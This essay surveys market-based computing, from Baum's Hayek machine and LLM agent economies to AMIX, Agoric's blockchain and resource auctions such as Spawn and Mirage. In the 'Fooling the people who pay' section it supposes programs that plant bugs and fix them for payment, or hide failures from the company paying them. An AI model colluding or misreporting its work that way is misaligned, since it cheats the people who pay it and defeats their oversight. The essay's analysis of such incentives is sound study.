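Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, ran the most direct test of these ideas. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced the Hayek machine, a learning system in which many small programs, or agents, bid for the right to act. Later versions cite Miller and Drexler for the principles that everything must have an owner, trades must be voluntary and payments must conserve money.

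The machine's other ancestor was John Holland's *bucket brigade*, in which simple rules bid to post messages and the winners pay the rules that were active just before them. Money can therefore flow back from a final reward to the early steps that made it possible. But Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber explain in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's system did not conserve money. Many rules were also active at once and usually shared the reward, so a rule could profit just by being active at the right moment, even if it did harm.

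Jürgen Schmidhuber added conservation of money in 1987, and Baum added strict property rights. In the Hayek machine, one agent at a time owns the whole problem. The next agent to act must buy it from the current owner, who can refuse to sell by making a higher bid, which costs nothing because the owner would be paying itself. Suppose three agents solve a problem worth 10 credits:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
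|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 to the outside world | 6 from the second agent | 2 |
| Second | 6 to the first agent | 9 from the third agent | 3 |
| Third | 9 to the second agent | 10 as the reward | 1 |

The first two agents earn money without receiving any of the reward directly. If the second had made the problem harder, the third would have bid less and the second would have lost money. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting money and usually take a tenth of their profits. Agents pay a small tax for the computing they use, and the system removes those that become too poor.

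The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The machine must copy the first stack onto the second by moving one block at a time, and it receives a reward only when the copy is complete. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, started with random programs and trained the machine on gradually larger puzzles. After about a week, their best run could solve almost 90 percent of puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high. Neural networks and genetic programming, which also evolves programs but without a market, could not get past eight blocks.

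More than a thousand agents had divided the work. A few cleared wrong blocks from the second stack, most tried different ways of adding correct ones, and others declared the puzzle finished. The 200-block result depended on a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the machine reached about 50 blocks, still far more than the other methods.

It did less well on other puzzles. One version solved a Rubik's cube 80 percent of the time after it was scrambled with 20 quarter-turns, but only 40 percent of the time after 30. Progress stopped after a few days in every version, because each further step needed a longer piece of code than random changes were likely to produce. In Rush Hour, a game about freeing a car from a traffic jam, the machine solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in at least one run.

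### Breaking the rules on purpose

Baum and Durdanovic also tested what happened without the market's rules. When agents could get money without solving problems, sometimes because of a bug in the code, they quickly did so and stopped cooperating. The same happened when new agents started with money from outside the economy. When high taxes drained money too fast, only more or less random agents remained. These results strongly support the argument about EURISKO.

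The test of property rights is less convincing. This version picked the winning bidder at random, with better chances for higher bids, instead of selling to the highest bidder, so an owner could no longer refuse to sell. It never solved puzzles larger than six blocks. But random choice also gives bad agents more turns, and a long solution may need hundreds of good turns in a row, so the loss of property rights may explain only part of the failure.

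Another experiment bears on the claim that direct markets would reward inventors better. Baum and Durdanovic let some agents specialize in creating others and earn royalties from them. After a week, this version did 30 to 50 percent better than one that replaced the specialists' creations with mutated programs. But the specialists used so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler one. In the simpler system, giving creators a quarter of their offspring's profits instead of nothing also made little difference.

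Other researchers had trouble getting similar results. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the machine, with some changes, and found that keeping it stable "still seems to remain an art". It typically reached five blocks and then stopped improving. When they gave it five agents already known to solve the puzzle and did not let it create more, it built stacks of 30. When it could create new agents, it progressed much more slowly, probably because each newcomer automatically won its first auction and disrupted the others. The Hayek machine is good evidence that a market can breed cooperating programs, but not that it will do so reliably.

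### Economies of language models

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a later version that uses second-price auctions. That version's designers proved that if every agent bids and acts in its own best interest given what the others do, the system as a whole makes the best possible decisions. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach this equilibrium.

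Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also point out that these systems differ greatly from real markets, because the agents take turns owning the whole problem, whereas people own separate things and work at the same time. The pair propose a "wide market" in which agents trade many separate goods, but calculating prices for all of them at once is often intractable. The 1988 proposal also has many owners of separate goods, so the Hayek machine tests only part of it.

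*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaced Baum's tiny programs with language models. Every agent uses the same model but has different written instructions. At each step, the agents decide whether they can help, and the highest bidder among those that decide they can pays the previous winner and then acts. Each agent also pays rent. Between tasks, the system removes bankrupt agents, writes improved instructions for their replacements, and makes slightly altered copies of rich agents.

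The results were good but mixed. On a set of mathematics problems, economies of agents built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B started at 15.9 percent and reached an average of 43.9 percent over several runs, with 57.0 percent in the best run. A single unrestricted copy of the model scores 51.9 percent, so the best economy beat it, but the economies did worse on average.

On questions about company finances, the economy did better than a single agent even on average. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which mattered:

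| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% |
| Without copies of rich agents | 33.5% |
| Without replacements for failed agents | 26.0% |
| One unrestricted agent | 45.0% |

The auction added 4.5 points, far less than copying good agents and replacing bad ones. Other kinds of evolution also copy and replace, so most of the benefit may have come from trial and selection rather than from trade. But Qi and colleagues used wealth to choose which agents to copy and remove, so the effects of trade and selection are hard to separate completely. They did not test what happens when agents can create money or take one another's property.

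One experiment tested whether a single agent could take over the market. When an agent with access to all the research tools was added, it multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while specialists with one tool each kept growing in number. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of monopoly, but the agent could not buy up its rivals or cut off their supplies, which is how a monopolist might keep its position.

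### Fooling the people who pay

Conserving money prevents a group of useless programs from supporting itself, but not from living on an outsider's money. Suppose a company pays 10 credits for every bug a program fixes. One program could introduce bugs while another repairs them, and the two could share the payments. Every credit comes from the company, no program steals anything, and the company's records show excellent work. Investors inside the market would have good reason to back the pair.

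The Hayek machine avoided this problem because its reward was hard to fake, as a simple check shows whether two stacks of blocks match. Buyers of research or large programs often cannot check what they receive, so they pay for signs of quality, such as confident writing or a high test score. A market that rewards these signs will breed programs that produce them as cheaply as possible. Miller and Drexler knew that profit has this flaw and described the temptation as "cheat customers, if your reputation won't catch up with you".

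A funder can reduce the problem by paying for results closer to what it wants. If the company paid for each month without a failure, the first program would no longer gain by adding bugs. But both programs could still earn the money by hiding failures from the company.

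## What became of the companies built on these ideas?

Miller and Drexler wanted programmers to earn money every time somebody used their work. In 1988 software companies mostly sold copies, and *Markets and Computation* argues that this discouraged programmers from building on one another's programs. Over the next four decades, a small group of friends and colleagues started several companies to put parts of the proposal into practice.

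### Five components in one program

Suppose a programmer writes a simple program that relies on five sophisticated ones that each sell for $100 a copy. If the new program cost only $50, people would buy it just to get one of the five, so their owners will demand licence fees that push its price to at least $500. The owners could make exceptions, but somebody would have to judge and negotiate each one.

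If each of the five owners charges 10 cents per use and the programmer adds 5 cents, each use costs 55 cents. Someone who needs the program ten times pays $5.50, while someone who needs it 2,000 times pays $1,100, more than the copy would have cost. The heavy user will also skip any use worth less than 55 cents, even though running the program once more costs almost nothing. Miller and Drexler accepted this loss because they thought the gains to occasional users would probably be larger. They pointed to Xerox, which had charged customers for using its first successful copier because the machine was too expensive to sell outright.

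Charging per use also makes it easier to change suppliers. Someone who owns a copy of a program can keep using it for free but must pay a lump sum to switch to a rival.

However, users still pay the sum of the owners' prices. In 1838 the economist Augustin Cournot showed that separate monopolists who each sell one part of a product charge more in total than a single owner would. Suppose people would use the program 100 times a day if it were free, and one time fewer for every cent it costs. A single owner of all five components would charge 50 cents and earn $25 a day. Five owners who set their prices separately would charge about 17 cents each, or 83 cents in total. People would use the program about 17 times a day, and the owners would earn less than $14 between them. Charging per use therefore works well only if most components have competitors.

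Miller already knew of a plan for splitting small payments among several authors. Ted Nelson, who conceived Xanadu, wanted readers to pay a small royalty for the text they received. When one document quoted another, the system would fetch the passage from the original and pay the original's author for it. If a page cost 1 cent and one-fifth of it was quotation, the quoted author would get a fifth of a cent. The 1988 papers apply much the same rule to programs that use other programs.

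### Opaque boxes and hosted software

Customers who can copy a program have little reason to pay for each use. Miller and Drexler saw two ways to prevent copying. The owner could keep the program on a guarded machine and let customers use it over a network, or customers could run it at home inside an *opaque box*, a computer that nobody could look into.

The box would contain a processor, memory, a battery, sensors that detect any attempt to open it, and the private half of a pair of encryption keys. Anyone could encrypt a program with the public half, but only the box could decrypt it. If the sensors detected tampering, the box would erase its memory, including the key. The disk would stay outside, so the box would encrypt everything it wrote there. Small branches of outside banks would run inside the box to handle royalties and would occasionally connect to the main banks. Shops could then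 sell CD-ROMs full of encrypted programs for very little, and customers would pay only for the programs they used.

Miller and Drexler thought many people would pay up to a few hundred dollars extra per machine for a much wider choice of software. One weakness of this design is that all of a manufacturer's boxes seem to share the same private key, so a thief who defeated the sensors in a single box could decrypt every program written for the others.

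Running software on a guarded machine turned out to be the better forecast. Many companies now run software on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet. They often divide the work as *Markets and Computation* proposed, with a simple program on the customer's machine handling the display while the valuable part stays with the company. This protects the company better than the customer, who often has to send it private data. Most of these companies also charge a monthly subscription, so occasional users pay as much as heavy ones.

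AI services come closer to the 1988 idea. Developers commonly pay for the amount of text a model reads and writes, and never receive a copy of the model. Miller and Drexler recommended selling knowledge as a service like this because its owner could keep it private for a time and charge for it until competition drove the price down towards the cost of computing. Some prices are now as small as they imagined. In a press release, Yield.xyz (2026) offered AI agents access to its investment service without registering, for as little as a tenth of a cent per call, though the offer doesn't show how many agents will pay.

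The forecast was much less accurate about components. Programmers now routinely build on one another's work, but mostly using open-source code, which they can copy for free. A program that combines several free components has no component prices to add up, so it needs no metering. Miller and Drexler knew that programmers could earn a reputation at universities by writing useful software, but they seem to have underestimated how far free sharing could spread into business. Charging per use would still help programmers whose free code earns them nothing.

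### Autodesk buys into two projects

Xanadu had very little money for most of the 1980s. Volunteers worked out its basic data structures in 1979 and then wrote code in their spare time while they looked for investors. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Chip Morningstar* (2019), Morningstar, one of the programmers, recalls a running joke that people who asked to join at trade shows could start on Monday and would be told "how much you got?" when they asked about pay.

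The money for Xanadu came from Autodesk, a company that made software for engineers and architects. Roger Gregory, who had kept Xanadu going for years, discussed it with John Walker, one of Autodesk's founders, at a conference around 1987. Phil Salin, the economist who had introduced Miller and Drexler to Hayek's work, helped negotiate the deal. He also told Walker about his own company, the American Information Exchange, or AMIX. Tech Monitor's *AUTODESK BUYS AMERICAN INFORMATION EXCHANGE STAKE* (1988) reported on 20 June that Autodesk had acquired a majority interest in AMIX. Xanadu and AMIX then shared offices in Palo Alto.

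Salin had studied the American long-distance telephone market and wondered what cheap communications and computing would do to the economy. He expected people to sell information to one another online. On existing services such as CompuServe, one large company sold information to many customers.

Autodesk's managers soon needed persuading that AMIX was a business. In *Understanding AMIX*, Walker (1989) told them that he had plenty of newspapers, journals and online services, but "I do not need information, I need answers". He compared AMIX to the Xerox copier, because there had seemed to be no market for fast copies on plain paper before the machine existed. He also warned that finishing the software, which was running late, would only give AMIX a chance to succeed.

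### How AMIX handled a sale

Morningstar led the engineering team. He hired Randy Farmer, who had built Habitat, an early online world, with him at Lucasfilm. Dean Tribble, who later founded two companies, helped design the contracts and the way customers negotiated them.

In January 1992, Whitaker forwarded AMIX's own description of its service to several mailing lists (*AMIX Introduction*, 1992). Sellers could offer a report, a piece of code or a typeface at any price from $1 to $500. Buyers read other customers' comments before they paid, and AMIX moved the money from the buyer's account to the seller's. A customer with a question could also hire a consultant for up to $2,000, after negotiating the terms through structured messages.

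Morningstar (2020), in *What Agoric Learned from the American Information Exchange About Online Markets*, uses a $500 article as an example of such a contract. The buyer pays half on agreement and half on delivery, and the writer must deliver by the end of the month. A computer can make the first payment as soon as both sides agree, check the delivery date, and make the second payment, but it can't check whether the article is what the buyer wanted.

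AMIX therefore let buyers and sellers agree in advance on what would happen if the buyer was dissatisfied. The contract could allow a reduced payment, for example, or a fixed number of revisions. If the two sides still disagreed, AMIX could send the whole record, including the negotiations, the agreed terms and the article itself, to an arbitrator, whose decision was binding. Miller and Drexler had proposed much the same arrangement for programs, which could post bonds with a trusted third party that judged their work.

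Buyers also needed to judge information before paying for it, but they couldn't inspect a report without receiving it. AMIX instead showed them the seller's history, including earlier buyers' reviews and how often the seller's contracts had led to disputes. This applied to people the positive reputation system that the 1988 papers had described for programs.

AMIX took its cut from the seller. It kept 40 percent of the first $50, 25 percent of the next $50, 15 percent of the next $400 and 10 percent of anything above that:

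| Price | AMIX's fee | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| $100 | $32.50 | $67.50 |
| $500 | $92.50 | $407.50 |
| $2,000 | $242.50 | $1,757.50 |

Each stage of a contract counted as a separate sale, so under the safer arrangement of two payments, the writer of the $500 article would pay two fees of $55, or $110 in total.

AMIX charged buyers $50 to open an account, $3 an hour to connect and $1 for every 100 kilobytes they transferred. Buyers also needed a fairly fast PC and a modem. With the modem AMIX specified, a one-megabyte program took more than an hour to download, which added about $13.50 in charges to its price. AMIX hoped market researchers would break up their expensive reports and sell the pieces cheaply, but its charges were largest, relative to price, on small purchases.

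AMIX used fewer of the 1988 ideas than its origins suggest. People, not programs, did the trading. Its document market sold copies of reports, which buyers could pass on to friends. *Markets and Computation* had criticized schemes for selling knowledge directly for this reason. Consulting avoided the problem because an answer to one customer's question may be worth little to anyone else. AMIX also had a simple form of memory rent. Gilmore (1990), in *Finding material that went around the net awhile ago*, reported that a user could pay to store old messages in the hope that others would buy them.

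### Why AMIX closed

Salin died in December 1991, before his exchange, AMIX, opened to the public. In January 1992 AMIX was still inviting sellers to list their goods for an opening in early summer. On 20 August Autodesk announced that it was dropping both AMIX and Xanadu. According to Autodesk's *Farewell, Xanadu* (1992), it returned its shares to the two companies rather than selling them to another company, and ended its support after 30 days.

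AMIX announced on the same day that it had recently opened to the public. But Walker recalled in Fourmilab's *CONTINUITY* (2021) that Autodesk pulled out before the planned official launch. Both accounts could be true if the market for software developers had opened but the wider launch had not happened. AMIX looked for new investors, failed to raise enough money and closed in 1993. It doesn't appear to have published customer or sales figures.

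Carol Bartz, Autodesk's new chief executive, said that AMIX didn't fit the company's main business. Walker thought the decision left AMIX without the resources to establish its market. He believed AMIX could have grown into the business that eBay later built. Morningstar told the Computer History Museum that "various things happened at Autodesk" but preferred not to discuss them on the record.

Gilmore had seen another problem two years before Autodesk left. The internet of 1990 did not allow commercial services, so AMIX could not use it to reach the people most likely to trade information online. AMIX had to supply its own software and connections, and persuade people to pay for both before they had seen what was for sale. It had already spent a lot of investors' money and needed many customers just to break even.

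These problems would have caused almost any online market to fail, so AMIX's failure is weak evidence against online markets. eBay's success a few years later shows that strangers will trade online if they can read one another's ratings. But people mostly used eBay to trade physical goods. The web brought eBay its customers, but it also gave people a huge amount of free information, which would have competed with AMIX's reports. With better timing, AMIX might have done well from consulting and still sold few documents.

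Xanadu lost its funding too and never became a commercial service, so the public never tried its split royalties.

### Agorics, Joule and the Digital Silk Road

Tribble next founded Agorics Inc., whose name came from the same word as the 1988 papers' title, and served as its chief technology officer. Agoric's *Who We Are* lists two of Agorics's projects. The company designed an information system for the stockbroker Charles Schwab's active traders, and it designed WebMart, a system for electronic contracts, for the research laboratory of the computer maker Sun. Microsoft later acquired Agorics.

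These projects used computers to help people trade, but Agorics' research was closer to the original proposal. Tribble worked there with Norman Hardy, the designer of KeyKOS, an operating system based on capabilities. By 1996 they and their colleagues were developing Joule, a programming language for applications spread over many machines. A Joule program consists of small objects that can all run at once and interact only through messages. Miller and Drexler had lacked this sort of foundation in 1988.

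Hardy and Tribble also worked on payments between machines. In the 1988 design, a trusted bank confirmed each payment, which would cost far too much for a payment of a thousandth of a cent. In "The Digital Silk Road", they suggested putting money into the data packets themselves. Each pair of neighbouring machines keeps a running balance, which changes whenever a packet passes between them.

Suppose Alice's machine sends a packet carrying 10 units of money to Bob's machine through Carol's. Alice now owes Carol 10 units. Carol keeps 2 as a fee and sends the packet on with the other 8, which she owes to Bob. If Bob later sends similar packets back, most of these debts cancel out. Each pair of neighbours settles the rest by ordinary means once it is large enough to be worth the effort. Bob doesn't need to trust Alice or even know who she is, because he collects only from Carol, and he can limit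 how much credit he gives her.

This is an elegant way to deal with the cost of tiny payments, but it works only if every machine along the route supports it. Internet companies found it simpler to charge customers a flat monthly fee.

In 1996 Miller, Hardy, Tribble and two others also published "An Automated Auction in ATM Network Bandwidth", in which programs bid for capacity on a high-speed network that used ATM, a method of sending data. It was one of the few attempts by people from the original circle to build the kind of resource market that *Incentive Engineering* had described.

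### Electric Communities and E

Morningstar and Farmer had meanwhile joined the programmer Douglas Crockford in a consulting partnership called Electric Communities. In the mid-1990s investors helped them turn it into a company. The partners wanted to build a virtual world that no single company controlled. Anybody would be able to run part of it on their own machine and invent new kinds of objects that worked with everybody else's.

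This was an open system in the 1988 sense, with the same security problem. If a visitor brings a sword into somebody's virtual house, the sword's code may run on the host's computer, and the host has no reason to trust whoever wrote it. Electric Communities created a language called E to address this problem and based it largely on Joule, and Miller became E's main designer. Objects in E can use only the capabilities they hold, even when they are on different machines.

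E also let an object send a message to a distant machine and keep working while it waited for the answer, using a placeholder called a *promise*. Promises are now a standard part of JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, so they are probably the most widely used idea to come out of these companies. They make it easier to write programs that communicate over slow networks, but they have nothing to do with prices.

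The virtual world was far too ambitious for a start-up. Marc Stiegler, who managed the project, coloured the tasks on his chart by how well they were going. Morningstar told the Computer History Museum that Stiegler had to add purple for tasks that needed "somebody's PhD thesis". Everything else depended on several of these purple tasks. Morningstar also thought that such worlds interested the people who built them far more than the people who used them. The company changed its name to Communities.com and raised more money, which Morningstar said it wasted.

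E outlived the company but provided only part of an agoric system. It protected information and access but gave objects no processor time or memory of their own. Its designers had good reason to begin with security, since objects can't trade safely without it.

### Agoric and its blockchain

In 2018 several of the same people started a company called Agoric. Wellfound lists Miller, Tribble, Bill Tulloh and Brian Warner as its founders, and Morningstar joined them. They planned to let ordinary programmers write *smart contracts*, programs that hold money or other assets and transfer them when agreed conditions are met. Morningstar says AMIX was possibly the first system of this kind.

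Agoric's contracts run in Hardened JavaScript, a restricted version of the language. Ordinary JavaScript lets one piece of code change basic functions that others rely on. The hardened version prevents this and lets a program affect only the objects it holds references to. Miller had been working towards this since E. JavaScript also had millions of programmers, whom the company hoped to attract.

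Users trade by making *offers*, which state what they will give and what they want in return. Agoric turned the escrow program from the 1988 papers into a standard service that handles these offers and protects users even if the contract's author made a mistake.

The contracts run on a blockchain, a network of computers called *validators* that all run the same instructions and agree on the result. Nobody has to trust a single bank, which removes the obstacle that Miller and Drexler could not overcome in 1988. But repeating the work on every validator uses far more computing. In 2025 Agoric's members discussed a proposal, listed on its forum, to limit the number of validators to 75, and a network of that size would run every contract 75 times. Miller and Drexler wanted markets to save computing resources, so such a system makes sense only when the trust it provides is worth much more than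 the computing.

Agoric originally had two tokens, according to its *Public Comment Request*. BLD helped secure the network. Users paid fees for running contracts in IST, which was meant to hold a steady value. A steady currency suits an agoric system because a change in price should reflect a change in supply or demand. If a fee is 10 tokens and the token loses half its value, computing becomes half as expensive even though its supply hasn't increased.

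IST didn't attract enough users. One contributor to Agoric's *Sunset Inter Protocol and Begin Wind-Down Process* calculated that spending $1 million a year on the IST system would mean selling 20 million BLD a year, based on BLD's nine-month average price of 5 cents. Agoric began winding down IST in July 2025, and BLD replaced it as the token for fees.

That spring, Tribble wrote an open letter to the members of Agoric. The company had cut its staff, and BLD's price had fallen noticeably. He acknowledged that the plan to recruit JavaScript programmers had been "overly optimistic" in the 2022 market. The company had enough money for more than two years and would now build its own product. In a discussion of the change in fees, Agoric told members it did not expect outside developers to build on its network for the time being.

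This was a significant retreat. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler wanted to test their ideas by running a system and opening it to outsiders. Agoric opened one, with working security and real money, but too few outsiders came. The result counts against the plan to attract programmers with a familiar language. It is a weak test of markets inside software, because Agoric never adopted the escalating-bid auction, the rental market for memory or the dividend algorithm.

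The new product, Ymax, spreads a customer's money among lending services on several blockchains. According to *The Agoric Road Ahead* (Mihailescu, 2025), software outside the blockchain makes a plan, partly with AI, and contracts on the blockchain enforce the rules for carrying it out. The customer approves the whole series of transactions with one signature. The planning software is rather like a business agent in the 1988 sense, because it makes market decisions for a simpler program that limits what it can do.

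By August 2026 customers had put more than $16 million through Ymax, according to Agoric's *$16M Is Deployed Through Ymax* (2026). The money was in USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar, and it belonged to the customers, so the total doesn't measure Agoric's income. One of the large customers was already an investor in Agoric. The company warned that such totals are easy to inflate with incentives. Agoric had a team of about 20, and Ymax was still an early-access test version.

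## What happened when markets for computing resources were built?

Most of these companies helped people trade with one another. Other researchers built markets for processor time, the oldest of which was in use twenty years before the 1988 papers.

### Paper bids at Harvard

In *A futures market in computer time* (1968), Ivan Sutherland described the token auction for time on Harvard's PDP-1, a computer that served one person at a time. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (2008), know of no earlier market for computing. Sutherland reported that the price rose and fell with demand, and that important projects got better access. Use of the machine also stayed steady over the month, whereas it often swung under schemes with monthly budgets. Users learned to bid sensibly, according to *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011).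 Because people made all the bids, the auction tested whether users would plan around prices but not whether programs could do so.

### Spawn, where programs did the bidding

Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center built Spawn, a system in which programs bid for time on workstations that would otherwise sit idle. In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) call the system the first working computational economy spread over a network. One of those colleagues, Huberman, had edited the book containing the 1988 papers.

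In Spawn, an idle workstation sold its processor time in slices, typically 60 seconds long, through sealed-bid second-price auctions. The winner had the whole machine for that slice, and paid nothing if nobody else bid. A program already running could keep the machine by paying the going price for the next slice. This mattered because Spawn could not move a program or restart it once it had stopped.

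The test programs were Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random inputs and average the results. They split easily into subtasks, so each ran as a tree. The user fed money into the top of the tree at a steady rate, and each manager program, which could not create money, divided its income among the subtasks below it. If 6 cents a second entered at the top and every manager split its income evenly between two subtasks, each subtask on the next level received 3 cents a second and each one on the level below that received 1.5. The tree grew when machines were cheap, because the subtasks could afford more of them, and shrank when prices rose.

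This is much like the expense account in the 1988 proposal, but with a steady income instead of a fixed sum. Spawn also let subtasks of the same program mark each other as friendly so that they didn't drive up the price by bidding against each other.

Three programs competed in each of two simulated networks, with these results:

| Machines | Shares of funding | Shares of processor time |
|---|---|---|
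| 36 | 62%, 31%, 6% | 68%, 26%, 6% |
| 64 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 52%, 31%, 17% |

Programs' shares of processor time matched their shares of funding fairly closely. On six real machines, a program that arrived late with 70 percent of the funding got about 60 percent of the processor time, and it won its first slice within about three minutes.

Prices also followed funding. In one test, 6 cents a second flowed into a network of six machines, so the average price should have been 1 cent per machine per second. The measured price was 0.98 cents and typically varied by about 13 percent. In another test, a new program doubled the total funding, and the price doubled within a few auctions.

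These prices mainly measured how much money the users had put in. The programs bid whatever they had, so doubling the funding doubled the price even if the work was no more valuable. The relative prices of different machines were more informative. The programs rated one model of workstation 1.4 times as useful as another, and its price settled at about 1.7 times the other's.

In larger networks, each machine communicated with only four neighbours, so well-funded subtasks tended to start near one another. This raised prices in some neighbourhoods while machines elsewhere stayed cheap. Waldspurger and colleagues removed the price differences by having managers fund only the subtasks on the cheapest machines.

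The market used about 10 percent of the machines' capacity with 60-second slices and less than 8 percent with 120-second slices. Much of this overhead came from keeping detailed logs and loading every program from one file server. But 60 seconds is 6,000 times as long as the 10-millisecond turn of a typical processor scheduler. The result supports Miller and Drexler's view that trading suits large transactions, but it is not evidence that trading would suit small ones.

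### A trial of the escalator

Spawn's designers also examined an auction in which bids rise steadily, as on the 1988 escalators. They simulated three bidders whose bids rose by $1, $2 and $3 per sale. The average price was $6, the sum of the three rates, as the formula for the steady price predicts. But individual prices swung between $3 and $8. The bidders should have won in the ratio 3:2:1. The actual ratio was 3.43:2:1 over a long run and much more erratic over shorter periods.

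Waldspurger and colleagues suggested dividing the processor directly in proportion to spending rates, since the auction produced roughly the same shares in the long run. The system can still announce a price, equal to the sum of the rates, without the price swings or the messages that bidding requires. This is a strong objection to using the escalator by default, but not to fixed bids held until the price is low.

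### Mirage and its users

Spawn's programs followed their designers' rules, and the system had no protection against forged money. A better test of selfish behaviour began in December 2004 at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. Researchers there had fixed 148 small wireless sensors to the ceiling for experiments, and outside groups wanted to use them too. A system called Mirage auctioned time on the sensors every hour for virtual money. A typical bid might offer a certain amount for the use of any 32 sensors for 8 hours within the next two days.

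*Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) reports on Mirage's first four months, when 11 research projects used 312,148 sensor-hours. Mirage shared the winners' payments among all the accounts, so a group that stayed away at busy times had more to spend later. To discourage hoarding, it also taxed savings above each account's starting balance by 5 percent every four hours.

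The bids for an hour of one sensor varied by a factor of more than 10,000, and prices rose sharply before conference deadlines. An equal split would not have reflected these differences. But the deadlines also gave users the strongest reasons to cheat.

At first everyone could see the waiting bids. One user often bid 1 or 2 units when nobody else was interested, planning to raise the bid if a rival appeared. Users bid once and perhaps changed the bid once, so an auction could close while an urgent user's bid was still too low. In theory, they would have kept outbidding each other until the sensors went to whoever valued them most.

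A more damaging trick exploited Mirage's 72-hour limit on advance sales. Before one deadline, every hour in that window was taken, so only one new hour became available as each hour passed. A user who needed 32 hours in a row had to wait for 32 to open, but a user who asked for 16 could take the first 16 and keep the first user waiting, however much the first user had bid. Users began asking for shorter and shorter blocks, until winning bids were for two hours.

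On 29 March 2005 the researchers changed the rules. They hid the bids and extended the calendar to 104 hours, but still required every booking to start within the first 72. The last 32 hours stayed free until a booking of the maximum length could fit, so long and short requests now competed at the same time.

Four days later a user found another weakness. A rival had offered 1,590 units for all 97 of the larger sensors for 32 hours, or 0.51 units per sensor-hour. The user offered 130 units for only 40 of them for 4 hours, or 0.81. Mirage accepted bids in order of price per sensor-hour, so the smaller request won. That left 57 sensors, which were no use to the other bidders because they all wanted the full 97. The user then took the 57 with two more bids, of 5 units and 1 unit. The total came to

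136 / (97 × 4) = 0.35 units per sensor-hour

The user had all 97 sensors for less per hour than the loser had offered.

The 1988 memory auction would have blocked this trick, since it stops at the first bid that does not fit and charges everyone that bid's price. But it would also have left the 57 sensors idle. Drexler and Miller avoided this waste by limiting each request to 1 percent of the memory, but such a limit would be useless to someone who needs every sensor at once. Ng and colleagues proposed either allowing each user only one bid at a time or searching for the best combination of bids instead of accepting them from the highest down.

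Mirage survived its users' tricks and was still running in 2008. The same group had less success with Bellagio, a market on PlanetLab, a research network of more than 800 machines. Unlike Mirage's users, who had no free alternative, every PlanetLab user already had a free, equal share of each machine, and Bellagio sold extra processor time. It received 23 bids in all and closed in the summer of 2005. AuYoung and colleagues note that memory or the speed of disk access held back many experiments, so a little more processor time was not worth the trouble of bidding.

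### Google's teams and their clusters

Google had a larger version of the problem. Its engineering teams needed processors, memory and disk space in clusters of machines around the world, and some clusters were crowded while others had room. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025), first presented in 2009, describes an internal market meant to even out use across the clusters.

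Each team received a budget and could buy, sell or swap long-term quotas. A team could ask for a bundle, such as processors, memory and disk space in the same cluster, and list several clusters that would do equally well. A program then raised the price of every resource in short supply, step by step. At each step it found each team's cheapest bundle and dropped any team whose limit was too low to cover it. It stopped when no resource had more demand than supply, and all winners paid the same unit prices. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, this took a few minutes.

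Google ran six of these auctions over several months. Most purchases were in clusters with spare capacity, and most sales were in crowded ones. Several large teams sold their places in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid well above the price elsewhere to stay, because moving would have meant reworking their software. Only the teams knew how much work that would take, which makes their choices a good real-world example of Hayek's local knowledge. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's bid and the price paid fell from 0.9 percent to 0.1 percent, as the teams learned what to expect. Some also began to buy in one auction to sell at a profit in the next.

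The experiment does not show how much of this the market achieved by itself, because Google deliberately set the starting prices high in crowded clusters and low in empty ones. A simple price list might have led many of the same teams to move. Stokely and colleagues acknowledge that with few bidders their system works much like such a list.

### Why most operators kept quotas

Most operators kept quotas and ordinary schedulers. In 2005, 17 years after Miller and Drexler's papers, Lai's *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* reported no market-based system that anyone could buy or download. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, by Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, lists reasons that had little to do with auction theory. Users found it hard to predict what a job would need, and harder to say what it was worth. Virtual money also needed constant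 attention, because heavy users ran out while others hoarded it. AuYoung's thesis, *Practical market-based resource allocation*, cites another reason, the fear that a live market would prove unfair or fragile.

Letting users set priorities for free also has a serious weakness. Lai simulated ten users who shared a processor and could label their own jobs as important. When labels cost nothing, everyone chose the highest priority. Once the processor was overloaded, jobs missed their deadlines and the value of the finished work fell to zero. When users had to pay for priority from a limited budget, the value stayed as high as if they had all been honest.

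Commercial clouds sell computing mostly at posted prices. In 2009 Amazon began renting spare machines to the highest bidders, at prices that could change every five minutes. *The Rise of RaaS* predicted that customers' software agents would soon trade processor time and memory by the second. Instead, in 2017 Amazon replaced the bidding with prices that it adjusts gradually.

### Gas as an expense account

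On a blockchain, strangers in effect share one machine and pay real money to use it. Ethereum runs smart contracts as well as recording payments. Every computer that checks the ledger repeats every step, so a contract stuck in an endless loop would hold them all up.

Ethereum prevents this by charging for each operation in units called *gas*. An addition costs 3 units, and storing a new 32-byte item costs at least 20,000. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit and must have enough money to cover it before it runs. Unused gas costs nothing. If the gas runs out, Ethereum undoes the transaction's changes but still charges for the work.

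When one contract calls another, it can pass on a limited part of its remaining gas, much like a capped expense account, so the second contract can't use up the rest. As in *Markets and Computation*, the user ultimately pays for everything. Gas covers only the machine charges, so a contract that wants a royalty has to collect it separately.

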